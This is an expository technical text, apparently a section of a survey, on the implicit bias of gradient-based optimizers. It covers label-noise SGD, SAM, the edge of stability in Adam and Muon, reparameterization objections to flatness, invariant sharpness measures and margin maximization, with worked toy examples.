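In the toy network, label noise with variance τ² keeps the expected square of the error r at τ² or more, so r doesn't settle at zero. By the formula for the imbalance, a² − b² then shrinks on average by a fraction of at least 4η²τ² per step, until a and b are equally large. This is the flattest solution, but gradient descent approaches it slowly. With η = 0.01 and τ = 0.1, it takes up to 250,000 steps to reduce the imbalance by a factor of about 2.7.

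The general argument reuses the third-order term from the edge of stability:

1. With label noise, the covariance of the gradient noise at a zero-loss point is αH for some constant α. Along an eigenvector with curvature λ, the noise has variance αλ.
2. The noise drives the iterate away from the zero-loss set and the curvature pulls it back. The two balance when the displacement has variance of about ηα/2. This does not depend on λ, because steeper directions have more noise but also a stronger pull.
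3. The third-order term therefore adds (ηα/4)∇tr(H) to the average gradient.
4. The loss undoes any movement off the zero-loss set, so only the movement along it accumulates.

As η goes to zero, the path along the zero-loss set Γ approaches the flow

dθ/dt = −∇_Γ tr H(θ),

where ∇_Γ is the gradient projected onto the directions tangent to Γ, and one unit of time corresponds to 4/(αη²) steps. Blanc and co-authors first proved a local version in 2020: label-noise SGD moves away from zero-loss points where the trace is not at a local minimum. Li, Wang and Arora proved the limiting flow in 2021.

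Unlike the stability conditions, this effect favors the flatter of two solutions even when both are stable. But the theorem requires that the zero-loss points form a smooth surface, that training has already come close to it, and that the step size η is very small, with the number of steps growing as 1/η². A flow that lowers the trace might also stop at a local minimum of the trace. Gatmiry and colleagues rule this out for a class of two-layer networks whose flattest solutions are simple.

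Li, Wen and Lyu (2025) show in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* that, near the zero-loss set, SGD generally lowers a weighted sum of curvatures, with weights that depend on the noise. Under label noise the weights are equal, so SGD lowers the trace of the Hessian H. Adam divides each parameter's step by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients, so under label noise it instead lowers tr(Diag(H)^½), the sum of the square roots of the Hessian's diagonal entries. Given two minima with diagonal entries (4, 4) and (9, 0), SGD favors the first because its trace is 8 rather than 9, while Adam favors the second because its square roots add up to 3 rather than 4. Adam thus favors minima whose curvature is concentrated in few parameters.

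The proof needs a small step size η and a slowly changing estimate of gradient size, whose decay rate β₂ must approach 1 as η² approaches zero. The noise is also essential. Li and colleagues cite a contrary result by Cattaneo and co-authors, who found that over shorter periods, full-batch Adam with typical settings approximately follows an equation that favors sharper regions.

### Sharpness-aware minimization

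SAM, which Foret and co-authors introduced in 2020, produces the displacement deliberately. Each update has two steps:

1. Move uphill by a fixed distance ρ, to w + ε, where ε = ρ∇L(w)/‖∇L(w)‖.
2. Compute the gradient there and apply it to the original weights, replacing w with w − η∇L(w + ε).

This takes two gradient computations per update instead of one. Because ε always has length ρ, the displacement does not shrink with the gradient near a minimum.

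In full-batch SAM, the uphill step amplifies the error along each eigenvector in proportion to the square of its curvature, so the direction of highest curvature comes to dominate. The gradient at w + ρu then has the same form as at the edge of stability, with ρ in place of x. The term ρλu averages out because it changes sign as the iterate bounces across the valley, but ½ρ²∇λ remains, so SAM lowers the largest Hessian eigenvalue.

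The batch size determines which measure of sharpness SAM lowers. With batches of one, the uphill step follows the gradient of a single example. At an interpolating solution with squared error, that example's Hessian 2gᵢgᵢᵀ has only one nonzero eigenvalue, which equals its trace. Averaged over the examples, the update therefore lowers the trace of the full Hessian. Wen and colleagues proved both results, and Bartlett and co-authors also proved that SAM lowers the largest eigenvalue, assuming that the minima form a smooth surface.

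### Adam, Muon and language models

Most large models are trained with Adam or newer optimizers, and language models never come near zero loss during pretraining. The theorems about the zero-loss set do not cover such training, but one can still check whether it reaches the edge of stability.

For Adam, the relevant curvature is that of the preconditioned Hessian D⁻¹H, where D is the diagonal matrix of typical gradient sizes. Its largest eigenvalue must stay below 2(1 + β₁)/(η(1 − β₁)), where β₁ sets how long Adam averages past gradients. At the usual β₁ = 0.9, this threshold is 38/η. Full-batch Adam also hovers around its threshold, but Fong and Yang (2026) prove in *Adam at the Edge of Stability* that it can get there without finding flatter regions. On a quadratic loss, the curvature never changes, but the preconditioned curvature still moves towards the threshold. When it is above the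 threshold, the oscillations grow, so the gradients and D grow and the preconditioned curvature falls. When it is below, the gradients and D shrink and it rises. Reaching the threshold is therefore weak evidence that Adam has moved to a flatter region. However, the central flow that Cohen and colleagues derive for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, also includes a pull towards lower curvature.

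The same caution applies to Muon, which replaces the gradient of each weight matrix with a matrix whose nonzero singular values are all about 1. Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability*, generalized sharpness to such methods and found that this generalized sharpness also rises to about 2/η or somewhat above. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, saw the same in language models trained with a version of Muon without momentum. But their measure divides the curvature by the size of the gradient. For the one-dimensional loss ½λx² it equals 1/|x|, whatever λ is, so it rises as the iterate approaches the minimum even though the curvature stays the same. They also found that consecutive updates were far from exact reversals, whereas gradient descent on a one-dimensional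 quadratic reverses its update exactly when the curvature is 2/η.

Cai and colleagues tested more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 pretraining runs with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, on models of 43 million to 787 million parameters. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation and looked for the smallest learning rate at which training on the approximation diverged. This was often close to the rate actually in use, which puts those runs at the edge of stability. But runs were not at the edge when the learning rate had decayed far enough or the batch size was below a certain value. The Hessian had negative eigenvalues throughout, so these checkpoints were not minima.

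Meterez and colleagues disagree with Cai and colleagues about small batches. They trained a model with 150 million parameters at batch sizes of 1, 64 and 1,024, and varied both the learning rate and the batch size in their quadratic approximations. At the largest batch size they found the familiar edge of stability. At the smaller ones they found a stochastic edge, where noise causes the instability and a smaller batch can trigger it. They object that changing only the learning rate, as Cai and colleagues did, cannot separate the two kinds of instability. That doesn't fully explain the disagreement, since a higher learning rate should trigger noise-driven instability too. The two groups also approximated the loss differently, and Meterez and colleagues left out the 1% of training sequences with the most extreme curvature.

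How sharpness changes over a whole run is clearer. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026), preconditioned sharpness stays at the stability threshold while the learning rate is constant and rises when the learning rate decays. In OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, a related measure of curvature fell rapidly at the start of training, then rose through the rest of pretraining and the stage after it. A large learning rate can hold sharpness down in such runs, but most schedules end by lowering the learning rate, which lets sharpness rise again.

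## Does reparameterization show that flatness is meaningless?

Stability limits and label-noise drift concern sharpness in the parameters that the optimizer updates. But many parameter settings usually compute the same function, and some are far sharper than others. The best-known objection to flatness, made by Laurent Dinh and colleagues in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, relies on this fact. They make two arguments, and some replies answer only one of them. In the rescaling argument, the network moves to a different point in the same parameter space, where it computes the same function. In the coordinate argument, the network stays the same but its parameters are written in different coordinates.

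### Rescaling a ReLU network

The rescaling argument relies on the fact that the ReLU activation function, φ(z) = max(0, z), satisfies φ(αz) = αφ(z) for any positive α. Suppose a network has one hidden layer, f(x) = θ₂φ(θ₁x), and we multiply every weight in θ₁ by α and divide every weight in θ₂ by α. The hidden activations are multiplied by α, and the second layer cancels that factor, so the output stays the same on every input. This includes inputs outside the training set, so the test error can't change either.

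The Hessian H does change. At the new point it equals DHD, where D is a diagonal matrix with 1/α for each first-layer weight and α for each second-layer weight. If the two layers originally contribute T₁ and T₂ to the trace, the new trace is

T₁/α² + α²T₂.

At a minimum where H is not zero, at least one of these contributions is positive, so some choice of α makes the trace arbitrarily large. The largest eigenvalue is at least as large as the largest diagonal entry, so it can also be made arbitrarily large.

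The toy network has no ReLU, but the same rescaling with α = 10 takes (1, 1) to (10, 0.1). The curvature for a falls from 2 to 0.02 and the curvature for b rises from 2 to 200, so the trace rises from 4 to 200.02.

Rescaling can also make a minimum look sharp by other measures. One measure calls a minimum flat if the Hessian has only a few steep directions, but in deeper networks Dinh and colleagues rescale several layers at once and make many directions steep. If the Hessian has rank r and the smallest layer has m weights, they can push r − m eigenvalues above any chosen value. Another measure is the worst rise in loss within a ball of radius ρ around the minimum. To make this rise large, they shrink the first layer until its norm equals ρ, so that the ball contains a network whose first layer is zero. That network gives the same output for every input, so the highest loss in the ball is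 at least that of the best constant prediction. They found no similar construction for ReLU networks when the ball covers only a random subspace of the parameters.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's definition, based on the size of the connected low-error region, fails in a different way. Dinh and colleagues prove that for a ReLU network this region has infinite volume around every minimum with nonzero layers, so the definition makes all such minima equally flat. The proof starts from a small box inside the region. Rescaling moves the box within the region and multiplies its volume by α to the power n₁ − n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of weights in the two layers. If these numbers differ, the box can grow without limit. If they are equal, repeated rescaling produces infinitely many non-overlapping boxes of the same volume. In the toy network with c = 1, the region where the loss is below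 ε lies between the curves ab = 1 − √ε and ab = 1 + √ε. Its area between a = 1 and a = A is 2√ε ln A, which grows without limit as A increases.

### Changing the coordinates

The coordinate argument applies to any model. Let g be a smooth one-to-one map and write the parameters as θ = g(η). The model still contains the same functions, and each predicts as well as before. But at a minimum, the Hessian of the loss with respect to η is JᵀHJ, where H is the Hessian with respect to θ and J is the matrix of derivatives of g. A suitable g can stretch the space around one minimum and compress it around another, which changes their relative sharpness.

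Even in linear regression, reparameterizing a single weight can make either of two equally sharp solutions the flatter one, depending on which weight is chosen. In the earlier example with the training input (1, 2) and target 5, the solutions (1, 2) and (5, 0) both have a Hessian trace of 10. Suppose we replace the first weight by a parameter u₁ with w₁ = sinh(u₁). The hyperbolic sine maps the real line smoothly and one-to-one onto itself, and its slope where it takes the value w is √(1 + w²). In the new coordinates, the trace at a solution is 2(1 + w₁²) + 8, which is 12 for (1, 2) and 60 for (5, 0). If we transform the second weight instead, the trace is 2 + 8(1 + w₂²), which is 42 for (1, 2) and 10 for (5, 0).

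### What the objection refutes

The rescaling argument refutes the claim that sharp minima predict badly, if sharpness means the trace, the largest eigenvalue or the worst rise in a full ball. Any ReLU network that predicts well can be rescaled to be as sharp as one likes without changing its predictions. But the argument does not refute the claim that the flattest solutions predict well, as Qiao and Wang (2025) point out in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*

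They refute that second claim separately, for the logistic loss (the two-class form of cross-entropy). They place n equally spaced inputs between −1 and 1, label them arbitrarily, and construct a ReLU network whose output at each input has the correct sign and size γ. The largest Hessian eigenvalue is at most of order (n²γ + 1)e^(−γ), which goes to zero as γ grows. The logistic loss hardly changes once an output is far on the correct side, so a network can memorize random labels and still be extremely flat. But in their experiments, gradient descent with a constant step size did not end at such solutions, especially with many training examples.

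The description-length argument also holds under rescaling. The sharp copy of a network needs a longer message than the balanced one, but a sender who only has to convey the function can rescale the network first and send the balanced copy. Rescaling does rule out the reverse inference, from a sharp minimum to a complex function.

### Rescaling cannot flatten without limit

Qiao and Wang add that rescaling cannot make a sharp solution arbitrarily flat. The rescaled trace, T₁/α² + α²T₂, is at least 2√(T₁T₂) by the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. In the toy network this lower bound is 4|c|. A low trace is therefore more informative about the function than a high trace, which may only reflect unbalanced layers.

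Ibayashi, Hamaguchi and Imaizumi (2021), in *Minimum sharpness*, turn the floor into a measure. For a ReLU network with D layers and no biases, they take the lowest trace that rescaling whole layers can reach:

minimum sharpness = D × (T₁ × T₂ × … × T_D)^(1/D),

where T_d is the contribution of layer d to the trace. Rescaling whole layers leaves this number unchanged because the factors cancel in the product.

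But one can also rescale a single ReLU unit, multiplying its outgoing weights by α and dividing its incoming weights by α. Take two hidden units whose weights all equal 1, and a single training input of 1 with target 2. The minimum sharpness is 8. Rescaling one of the units by 10 raises it to 40.4 without changing the function. Minimizing over every parameter setting that computes the function would fix this, and would give the induced regularizer, which depends only on the function.

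Some common architectures set no useful lower limit on curvature. With weight normalization, engineers write a weight vector as w = s·v/‖v‖ and train the scale s and the vector v. Multiplying v by 10 leaves w unchanged and divides the curvature with respect to v by 100. Dinh and colleagues conclude that every minimum has copies that are arbitrarily flat and copies that are arbitrarily sharp with respect to v. Low curvature in v may therefore only mean that v is long.

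### The optimizer's own coordinates

Another reply is that the coordinates are not arbitrary, because gradient descent depends on them. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023) explain this in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* using a metric, a rule that assigns a length to each small step in parameter space. Ordinary gradient descent implicitly uses the Euclidean metric, in which the squared length of a step is the sum of the squared changes in the parameters. Running ordinary gradient descent in new coordinates therefore uses a different metric, and training follows a different path.

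In the regression example, gradient flow from zero ends at the weights (1, 2). If one trains u₁ instead of w₁, the first weight moves faster by a factor of 1 + w₁², and gradient flow from zero ends at about (1.32, 1.84). The prediction for the new input (1, 0) is then 1.32 instead of 1. So the new coordinates describe the same set of functions, but training picks a different one. (It does not pick the flattest one in those coordinates, which is (0, 2.5).)

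Sharpness in the optimizer's coordinates is also meaningful because it limits where gradient descent can settle. Training would not have stayed at many of the sharp copies in the rescaling argument, such as (10, 0.1) with a step size of 0.1.

Still, this sharpness partly reflects where training started. *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) gives a short proof that if a continuous family of transformations leaves the loss unchanged, the gradient is perpendicular to the directions in which they move the parameters. In a small attention model, the share of the gradient in such directions was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error, compared with 0.35 when random numbers replaced the gradient. Gradient flow therefore does not balance the layers. In the toy network, starting from (3.5, 0.3) leads to the minimum of sharpness 24.6 mentioned earlier, while starting from (1.025, 1.025), which has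 almost the same product, leads to a minimum of sharpness 4. Large steps and label noise do reduce the imbalance, so how well sharpness reflects the function depends on the details of training.

The relevant coordinates also differ between optimizers. In *Towards Theoretically Understanding Why SGD Generalizes Better Than ADAM in Deep Learning*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2020) model how long an optimizer takes to leave a low-loss basin when the gradient noise has occasional large jumps. They find that Adam takes longer than SGD to leave the same basin, partly because Adam evens out the noise by rescaling each coordinate. They suggest that a measure of basin size that does not depend on how the parameters are scaled could answer Dinh's objection.

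Kristiadi and colleagues assign Adam a metric based on squared gradients and report that Adam's minima are much sharper than SGD's once they account for the metric. Their result does not depend on the coordinates, but it compares sharpness values from two different metrics. Adam's minima may look sharper only because Adam's metric shrinks with the gradients.

### Invariant measures

The third reply is to define sharpness so that reparameterization cannot change it. For a change of coordinates, Kristiadi and colleagues give a general recipe. Represent the metric by a matrix G, so that a small step ε has squared length εᵀGε, and measure the curvature relative to it:

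S_G = tr(G⁻¹H).

If J now denotes the matrix of derivatives of the new parameters with respect to the old ones, then H becomes J⁻ᵀHJ⁻¹ at a minimum and G becomes J⁻ᵀGJ⁻¹. G⁻¹H therefore becomes J(G⁻¹H)J⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues as G⁻¹H, and therefore the same trace and determinant. For example, if a parameter has curvature 2 and metric 1, expressing it in units three times smaller changes the curvature to 2/9 and the metric to 1/9, so their ratio is still 2.

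This works for any metric, including the Euclidean one, if we transform the metric along with the parameters. It answers the coordinate argument but not the rescaling argument. With the Euclidean metric, S_G still differs between (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), because these are different points in the same coordinates. Kristiadi and colleagues leave such symmetries to future work.

*Monge SAM* (Jacobsen and Arvanitidis, 2025) introduces a version of SAM with the same gap. The method uses the metric G = I + ∇L∇Lᵀ, which measures distances along the loss surface. At a minimum the gradient is zero and G is the identity, so the method behaves like ordinary SAM. When tested on the toy loss with c = 1, starting from (−1.5, 0.5), it moves along the zero-loss curve to the balanced point (−1, −1), so it still distinguishes between equivalent networks.

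To be unaffected by rescaling, the metric has to change with the weights in a way that offsets the rescaling. Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and co-authors introduced in 2021, limits each weight's change in proportion to its size. To second order, it replaces the largest eigenvalue of H with the largest eigenvalue of WHW, where W is the diagonal matrix of absolute weights. Rescaling multiplies a weight by α and divides its curvature by α², so the two effects cancel in WHW. In the toy network, the largest eigenvalue of WHW is 4c² at every minimum. Relative flatness, from Petzka and co-authors, similarly multiplies the curvatures in one layer by products of that layer's weights.

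Tahmasebi, Soleymani and colleagues (2024), in *A Universal Class of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms*, object that adaptive sharpness handles only scaling. Transformers have other symmetries. An attention head compares two inputs by multiplying each by a matrix, W_Q or W_K, and taking the inner product of the results. Rotating the outputs of both matrices together leaves every inner product unchanged (*Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, 2026). The rotation does not change the Hessian's eigenvalues, but it can change adaptive sharpness. Suppose the two results are both (1, 0) for an input of 1 and the target for their inner product is 1. Rotating both by 45 degrees reduces the adaptive sharpness from 4 to 2. Tahmasebi and colleagues propose using the determinant of the Hessian instead. In the toy network, rescaling does not change the determinant,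 but the determinant is zero at every minimum. In a footnote they specify the product of the nonzero eigenvalues, which in the toy network equals the trace and so changes under rescaling.

The Fisher information matrix can make a flatness measure invariant under a wider range of reparameterizations. It measures how much the network's predicted probabilities change when the parameters change, so it depends on the parameters only through the function. In *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026) use it as the metric G in tr(G⁻¹H) and prove that the result is the same under any smooth reparameterization that preserves the function. The proof requires G to be invertible, but Kristiadi and colleagues note that it isn't in overparameterized networks, because some parameter changes don't affect the predictions. In practice, Ahmed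 and colleagues keep only the diagonal of G and add a small constant to it, which they acknowledge makes the invariance approximate.

At interpolating solutions with squared error, H is exactly 2G if the Fisher matrix is computed on the training inputs. Even with a generalized inverse, the trace is then just twice the number of independent directions that affect the training outputs. In the toy network, it is 2 at every minimum with nonzero c. The experiments by Ahmed and colleagues use cross-entropy, for which H has an additional term. The Fisher–Rao norm θᵀGθ, which Liang and co-authors proposed in 2019, avoids the inverse but has a similar limitation. For a ReLU network without biases and with squared error, it equals the square of the number of layers times the mean squared output, which on the training inputs is the same for every interpolating solution.

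### Quotient flatness

Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, removes the symmetries before measuring anything. All parameter settings that a chosen group of symmetries connects become a single point in a new space, the quotient. Miyagawa puts a metric on this space and defines quotient flatness as the trace of the loss's Hessian there, relative to that metric. Despite the name, a low value means a flat solution. At an interpolating solution, with the loss defined as half the mean squared error, it equals

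(1/n) Σᵢ ‖∇_Q f(xᵢ)‖²,

the average squared gradient of the outputs with respect to position in the quotient. This measure withstands every symmetry in the chosen group as well as changes of coordinates. *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) cites work arguing that transformers need such a construction because their symmetries go beyond rescaling.

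Miyagawa proves that if SGD with batch size B and step size η is mean-square stable at a solution, the solution's quotient flatness is at most 2B/η. In a test on a small ReLU network with 27 combinations of step size and batch size, all 11 stable combinations satisfied the bound. But the theorem assumes that SGD runs in the quotient space, whereas real SGD runs in the original parameters. Ordinary stability differs between (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), which are the same point in the quotient. The lowest trace among equivalent networks does not have this problem. If ordinary SGD is stable only where the trace is at most 2/η, then the lowest trace at any stable solution is also at most 2/η.

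A second theorem connects quotient flatness to smoothness in the input, which is one sense of simplicity. The first layer acts on the input only through the product W₁x, so a network whose output is insensitive to W₁ is also fairly insensitive to x. The average of ‖∇ₓf(xᵢ)‖² over the training inputs is at most Λ²C²/ρ² times the quotient flatness. Here Λ is the largest singular value of W₁ in a chosen representative of the network, ρ is the smallest norm among the training inputs, and C is a constant that relates gradients in W₁ to gradients in the quotient.

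This controls the function only at the training inputs. To bound the test error, Miyagawa also assumes that most test inputs lie close to a training input, that the network is linear up to a constant in each such neighbourhood, and that the target function changes slowly. Miyagawa's experiment satisfies the first condition by drawing every test input from within 0.15 of one of 25 training inputs, but high-dimensional data may be too spread out to satisfy it. The theory also excludes parameter settings that some symmetry leaves unchanged, such as those where all of a hidden unit's weights are zero. This omission is significant because networks that ignore some of their units are simple in an obvious sense.

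### The choice of metric

Removing the symmetries does not determine the metric, and flatness depends on which metric is used. In the toy network, the quotient has one coordinate, the product p = ab, and the loss (p − c)² has second derivative 2. If a small step dp has squared length g(p)dp², the quotient flatness at the minimum is 2/g(c). With g = 1, this is 2 for every function. With g = 1/(2|p|), it is 4|c|, the lowest Hessian trace among equivalent networks. With g = 1/(2p²), it is 4c², the adaptive sharpness. Rescaling changes none of these values.

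With two inputs, the choice can reverse a ranking. Let f(x) = a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂, with the training input (1, 2) and target 5 as before, and write w₁ and w₂ for the two products. The lowest trace that rescaling the two pairs can reach is 4(|w₁| + 4|w₂|), and the adaptive sharpness is 4(w₁² + 4w₂²). The Fisher-based trace, with a generalized inverse, is 2 for both of the solutions considered earlier:

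| Measure | w = (1, 2) | w = (5, 0) | Flatter solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest trace | 36 | 20 | (5, 0) |
| Adaptive sharpness | 68 | 100 | (1, 2) |
| Fisher-based trace | 2 | 2 | neither |

The lowest trace favors the function that ignores the second input, while adaptive sharpness favors the one that uses both. Rescaling a pair of weights changes neither measure, so invariance gives no reason to prefer one over the other. One could instead choose the measure that better predicts test error, or the one that training lowers. Label-noise SGD lowers the trace in the coordinates used for training, and (5, 0) has the lowest trace of the solutions that fit this example.

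## What does gradient descent's preference for large margins select?

The results on flatness mostly concern squared error, where training can converge to a minimum. Once a model can classify every training example correctly, the logistic loss and cross-entropy have no minimum at finite weights. The weights therefore keep growing throughout training, and gradient descent's preference shows only in the direction they grow.

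### Why the weights never stop growing

The logistic loss of a linear classifier f(x) = w·x on an example with label y = 1 or −1 is ln(1 + e^(−y f(x))), which approaches zero as y f(x) grows but never reaches it. If the data are separable, some w* gives y w*·x > 0 on every example. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that a small step along w* then lowers the loss from any starting point, so the gradient is not zero at any finite w. But gradient descent with a small enough step size drives the gradient towards zero, which is possible only if the weights grow without bound.

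Flatness cannot choose between directions here, because the logistic loss becomes arbitrarily flat along every direction that separates the data. The directions do differ in their margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example:

γ(w) = the smallest value of y w·x / ‖w‖ over the training examples.

Soudry and colleagues prove that gradient descent approaches the direction with the largest margin. More precisely,

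w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the vector of least norm that satisfies y w·x ≥ 1 on every example. For almost all data sets the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded. Least norm and largest margin are the same condition, because the margin of ŵ is 1/‖ŵ‖. The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. When every y w·x is large, the loss on an example is about e^(−y w·x), and the negative gradient is the sum of e^(−y w·x) y x over the examples.
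2. The examples nearest the boundary dominate this sum. If two examples have y w·x equal to 10 and 20, the first counts about 22,000 times as much. Doubling the weights raises the factor to about 485 million.
3. In the long run, the gradient is therefore a combination of the nearest examples (the support vectors) with nonnegative coefficients. The starting weights become negligible, so w points along such a combination too.
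4. This is what the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for the least-norm problem require. They say that no small change could reduce the norm, to first order, without violating a constraint. For a linear classifier, any point that satisfies them is the global optimum.

The same calculation gives the logarithm. If w = ŵ log t, then y w·x = log t for the support vectors, so the gradient is of order 1/t, and steps of that size add up to log t.

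The limit does not depend on the starting point or on the step size, as long as the steps are small enough. With squared error, gradient descent on a linear model instead ends at the fit closest to where it started. The limit does depend on the shape of the loss. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove the same limit for a large family of losses that fall faster than any power of y f(x), and show that the result fails for losses with heavier tails.

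### How slowly the margin grows

After t steps, the loss has fallen as 1/t, but the gap between the current margin and the largest one has shrunk only as 1/log t. Halving the gap therefore requires squaring the number of steps. The gap at a thousand steps halves by a million steps and halves again by a trillion.

Soudry and colleagues looked for this slow phase in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR10. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the norm of the last layer doubled from 13.6 to 27.5 and the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003. The validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18, while the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. The theory explains the rising loss well, because the loss on every image the network still gets wrong grows with the weights. It explains less of the fall in error. The validation error had already reached 9.1% by epoch 400, when the network still misclassified 0.07%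 of its training images, so most of the improvement came before the stage the theorem describes.

### The optimizer sets the norm

"Least norm" can refer to norms other than the Euclidean norm, ℓ2. Gradient descent takes the step that lowers the loss fastest among all steps of a given Euclidean length, and steepest descent generalizes this to other norms. With the ℓ1 norm (the sum of absolute values), steepest descent becomes coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest derivative. With the ℓ∞ norm (the largest absolute value), it becomes sign descent, which changes every weight by the same amount. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, prove that on separable data with exponential loss, steepest descent in any norm maximizes the margin relative to that norm.

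A small example shows how much this matters. Let the training inputs be (1, 3) with label 1 and (−1, −3) with label −1. The two features always agree, and either one alone classifies the data perfectly, but the second is three times as large. The constraint y w·x ≥ 1 becomes w₁ + 3w₂ ≥ 1, and each norm has its own smallest solution:

| Optimizer | Norm | Weights | Share of the output from the first feature |
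|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | ℓ2 | (0.1, 0.3) | 10% |
| Sign descent | ℓ∞ | (0.25, 0.25) | 25% |
| Coordinate descent | ℓ1 | (0, 1/3) | 0% |

The gradient is always a multiple of (1, 3). Starting from zero, gradient descent therefore moves along (1, 3), sign descent moves along (1, 1), and coordinate descent changes only the second weight. All three resulting classifiers label the training data correctly, but on the new input (2, −1) their outputs are −0.1, 0.25 and −1/3, so the sign descent classifier predicts the opposite class from the other two.

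Some optimizers don't maximize the margin in any fixed norm. AdaGrad, for example, divides each weight's step by the accumulated size of its past gradients. Gunasekar and colleagues show that this accumulated size stays finite, so early gradients keep their influence and the limit can depend on the starting point and the step size.

### Networks with several layers

The margin is also meaningful for the many networks that are homogeneous. A network is homogeneous of order D if multiplying all its parameters θ by a positive number c multiplies its output by c^D. ReLU networks without bias terms are homogeneous, with D equal to the number of layers. The normalized margin of a homogeneous network is the smallest y f(x) over the training set, divided by ‖θ‖^D.

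In *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Lyu and Li (2019) study a smoothed version of the normalized margin, log(1/ℒ) / ‖θ‖^D, where ℒ is the total exponential loss. Once ℒ is below 1, every training example is classified correctly, and they prove that from then on the smoothed margin never decreases under gradient flow. It rises whenever the direction of θ changes. Because it is also bounded above, there must be times when the direction barely changes relative to the growth of the weights. At those times, θ nearly satisfies the KKT conditions for minimizing ‖θ‖² subject to y f(x) ≥ 1. Every direction that θ keeps returning to is a KKT point of this problem.

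Lyu and Li did not show that the parameters converge to one direction, and for some smooth homogeneous functions the parameters spiral forever. In *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, Ji and Telgarsky (2020) prove that the direction does converge for homogeneous networks built from the usual kinds of layer. In their experiments on CIFAR10, the margins also converged in a DenseNet, which the theorem does not cover because the network has biases and skip connections.

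A KKT point of a nonlinear network need not have the largest margin. Consider the network f(x) = a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂ on the two-feature data. The parameters a₁ = b₁ = 1 and a₂ = b₂ = 0 satisfy the KKT conditions with a normalized margin of 0.5, although a₁ = b₁ = 0 and a₂ = b₂ = 1 would give 1.5. At the first point, the derivatives with respect to a₂ and b₂ are both zero, so gradient descent leaves these parameters at zero and never uses the larger feature. Lyu and Li describe KKT points in general as having the largest margin for a linear classifier whose features are the network's derivatives at that point.

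Gradient flow rarely ends at the bad point in this example. The sum a₂ + b₂ grows as the cube of a₁ + b₁, so the second feature eventually dominates unless a₂ + b₂ starts at exactly zero. But the ratio of a₁b₁ to a₂b₂ falls only as (log t)^(−2/3), so slowly that the starting point would still matter in practice. Ji and Telgarsky prove that training reaches the global maximum in deep linear networks. They also prove that it comes close to the global maximum in two-layer networks with squared ReLU units, if the directions of the hidden units cover the possible directions finely enough.

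The example also shows that the architecture helps to set the norm. For given products w₁ = a₁b₁ and w₂ = a₂b₂, the smallest possible ‖θ‖² is 2(|w₁| + |w₂|). Minimizing the ℓ2 norm of the parameters therefore minimizes the ℓ1 norm of the products. Gradient descent on this network ends at (0, 1/3), whereas on the plain linear model it ends at (0.1, 0.3). (With matrices in place of single numbers, the nuclear norm takes the place of ℓ1, which favors low rank.)

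The margin of a deep network also grows slowly, so ordinary training stops long before the limit. Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST for 10,000 epochs. At a constant learning rate, the normalized margin reached about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, it reached about 1.2 × 10⁻³, but by then the loss was below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, far smaller than standard floating-point numbers can represent.

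### Adam and the learning-rate schedule

*Flavors of Margin* (2024) extends the KKT result to steepest descent in any norm on homogeneous networks. Adam is not a form of steepest descent, but it acts like one, sign descent, when a weight's gradients change slowly. Adam divides the gradients' average by their typical size, which in that case gives about 1 or −1.

In *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) prove that Adam approaches a KKT point of the ℓ∞ margin-maximization problem for such networks if the direction of the parameters converges and the learning rate decays faster than t^(1/D − 1), or faster than 1/√t for two layers. To test this, they trained two-layer networks to tell even from odd digits on 2,048 MNIST images. Normalized gradient descent reached the largest ℓ2 margin, while Adam and sign descent with momentum reached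 the largest ℓ∞ margins.

Few people decay the learning rate that fast. In a later paper, Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, consider learning rates proportional to t^α, where α = 0 is a constant rate, and find three regimes:

| Schedule | With three layers | Margin that Adam favors |
|---|---|---|
| α < 1/D − 1 | α below −0.67 | ℓ∞ |
| 1/D − 1 ≤ α ≤ 1/D − ½ | α from −0.67 to −0.17 | ℓ∞, if the gradient's direction converges and no component of it vanishes |
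| α > 1/D − ½ | α above −0.17, including a constant rate | a weighted ℓ2 margin that differs from run to run |

The regimes differ in how fast the gradients shrink compared with how fast old gradients decay from Adam's running average. In the last regime, the gradients shrink so quickly that large early gradients keep dominating the average of squared gradients. The ratios between Adam's divisors then stop changing, and Adam behaves like gradient descent with a separate fixed learning rate for each weight. It favors solutions with a small value of Σ sⱼθⱼ², where sⱼ is the fixed divisor for weight j, up to a common factor.

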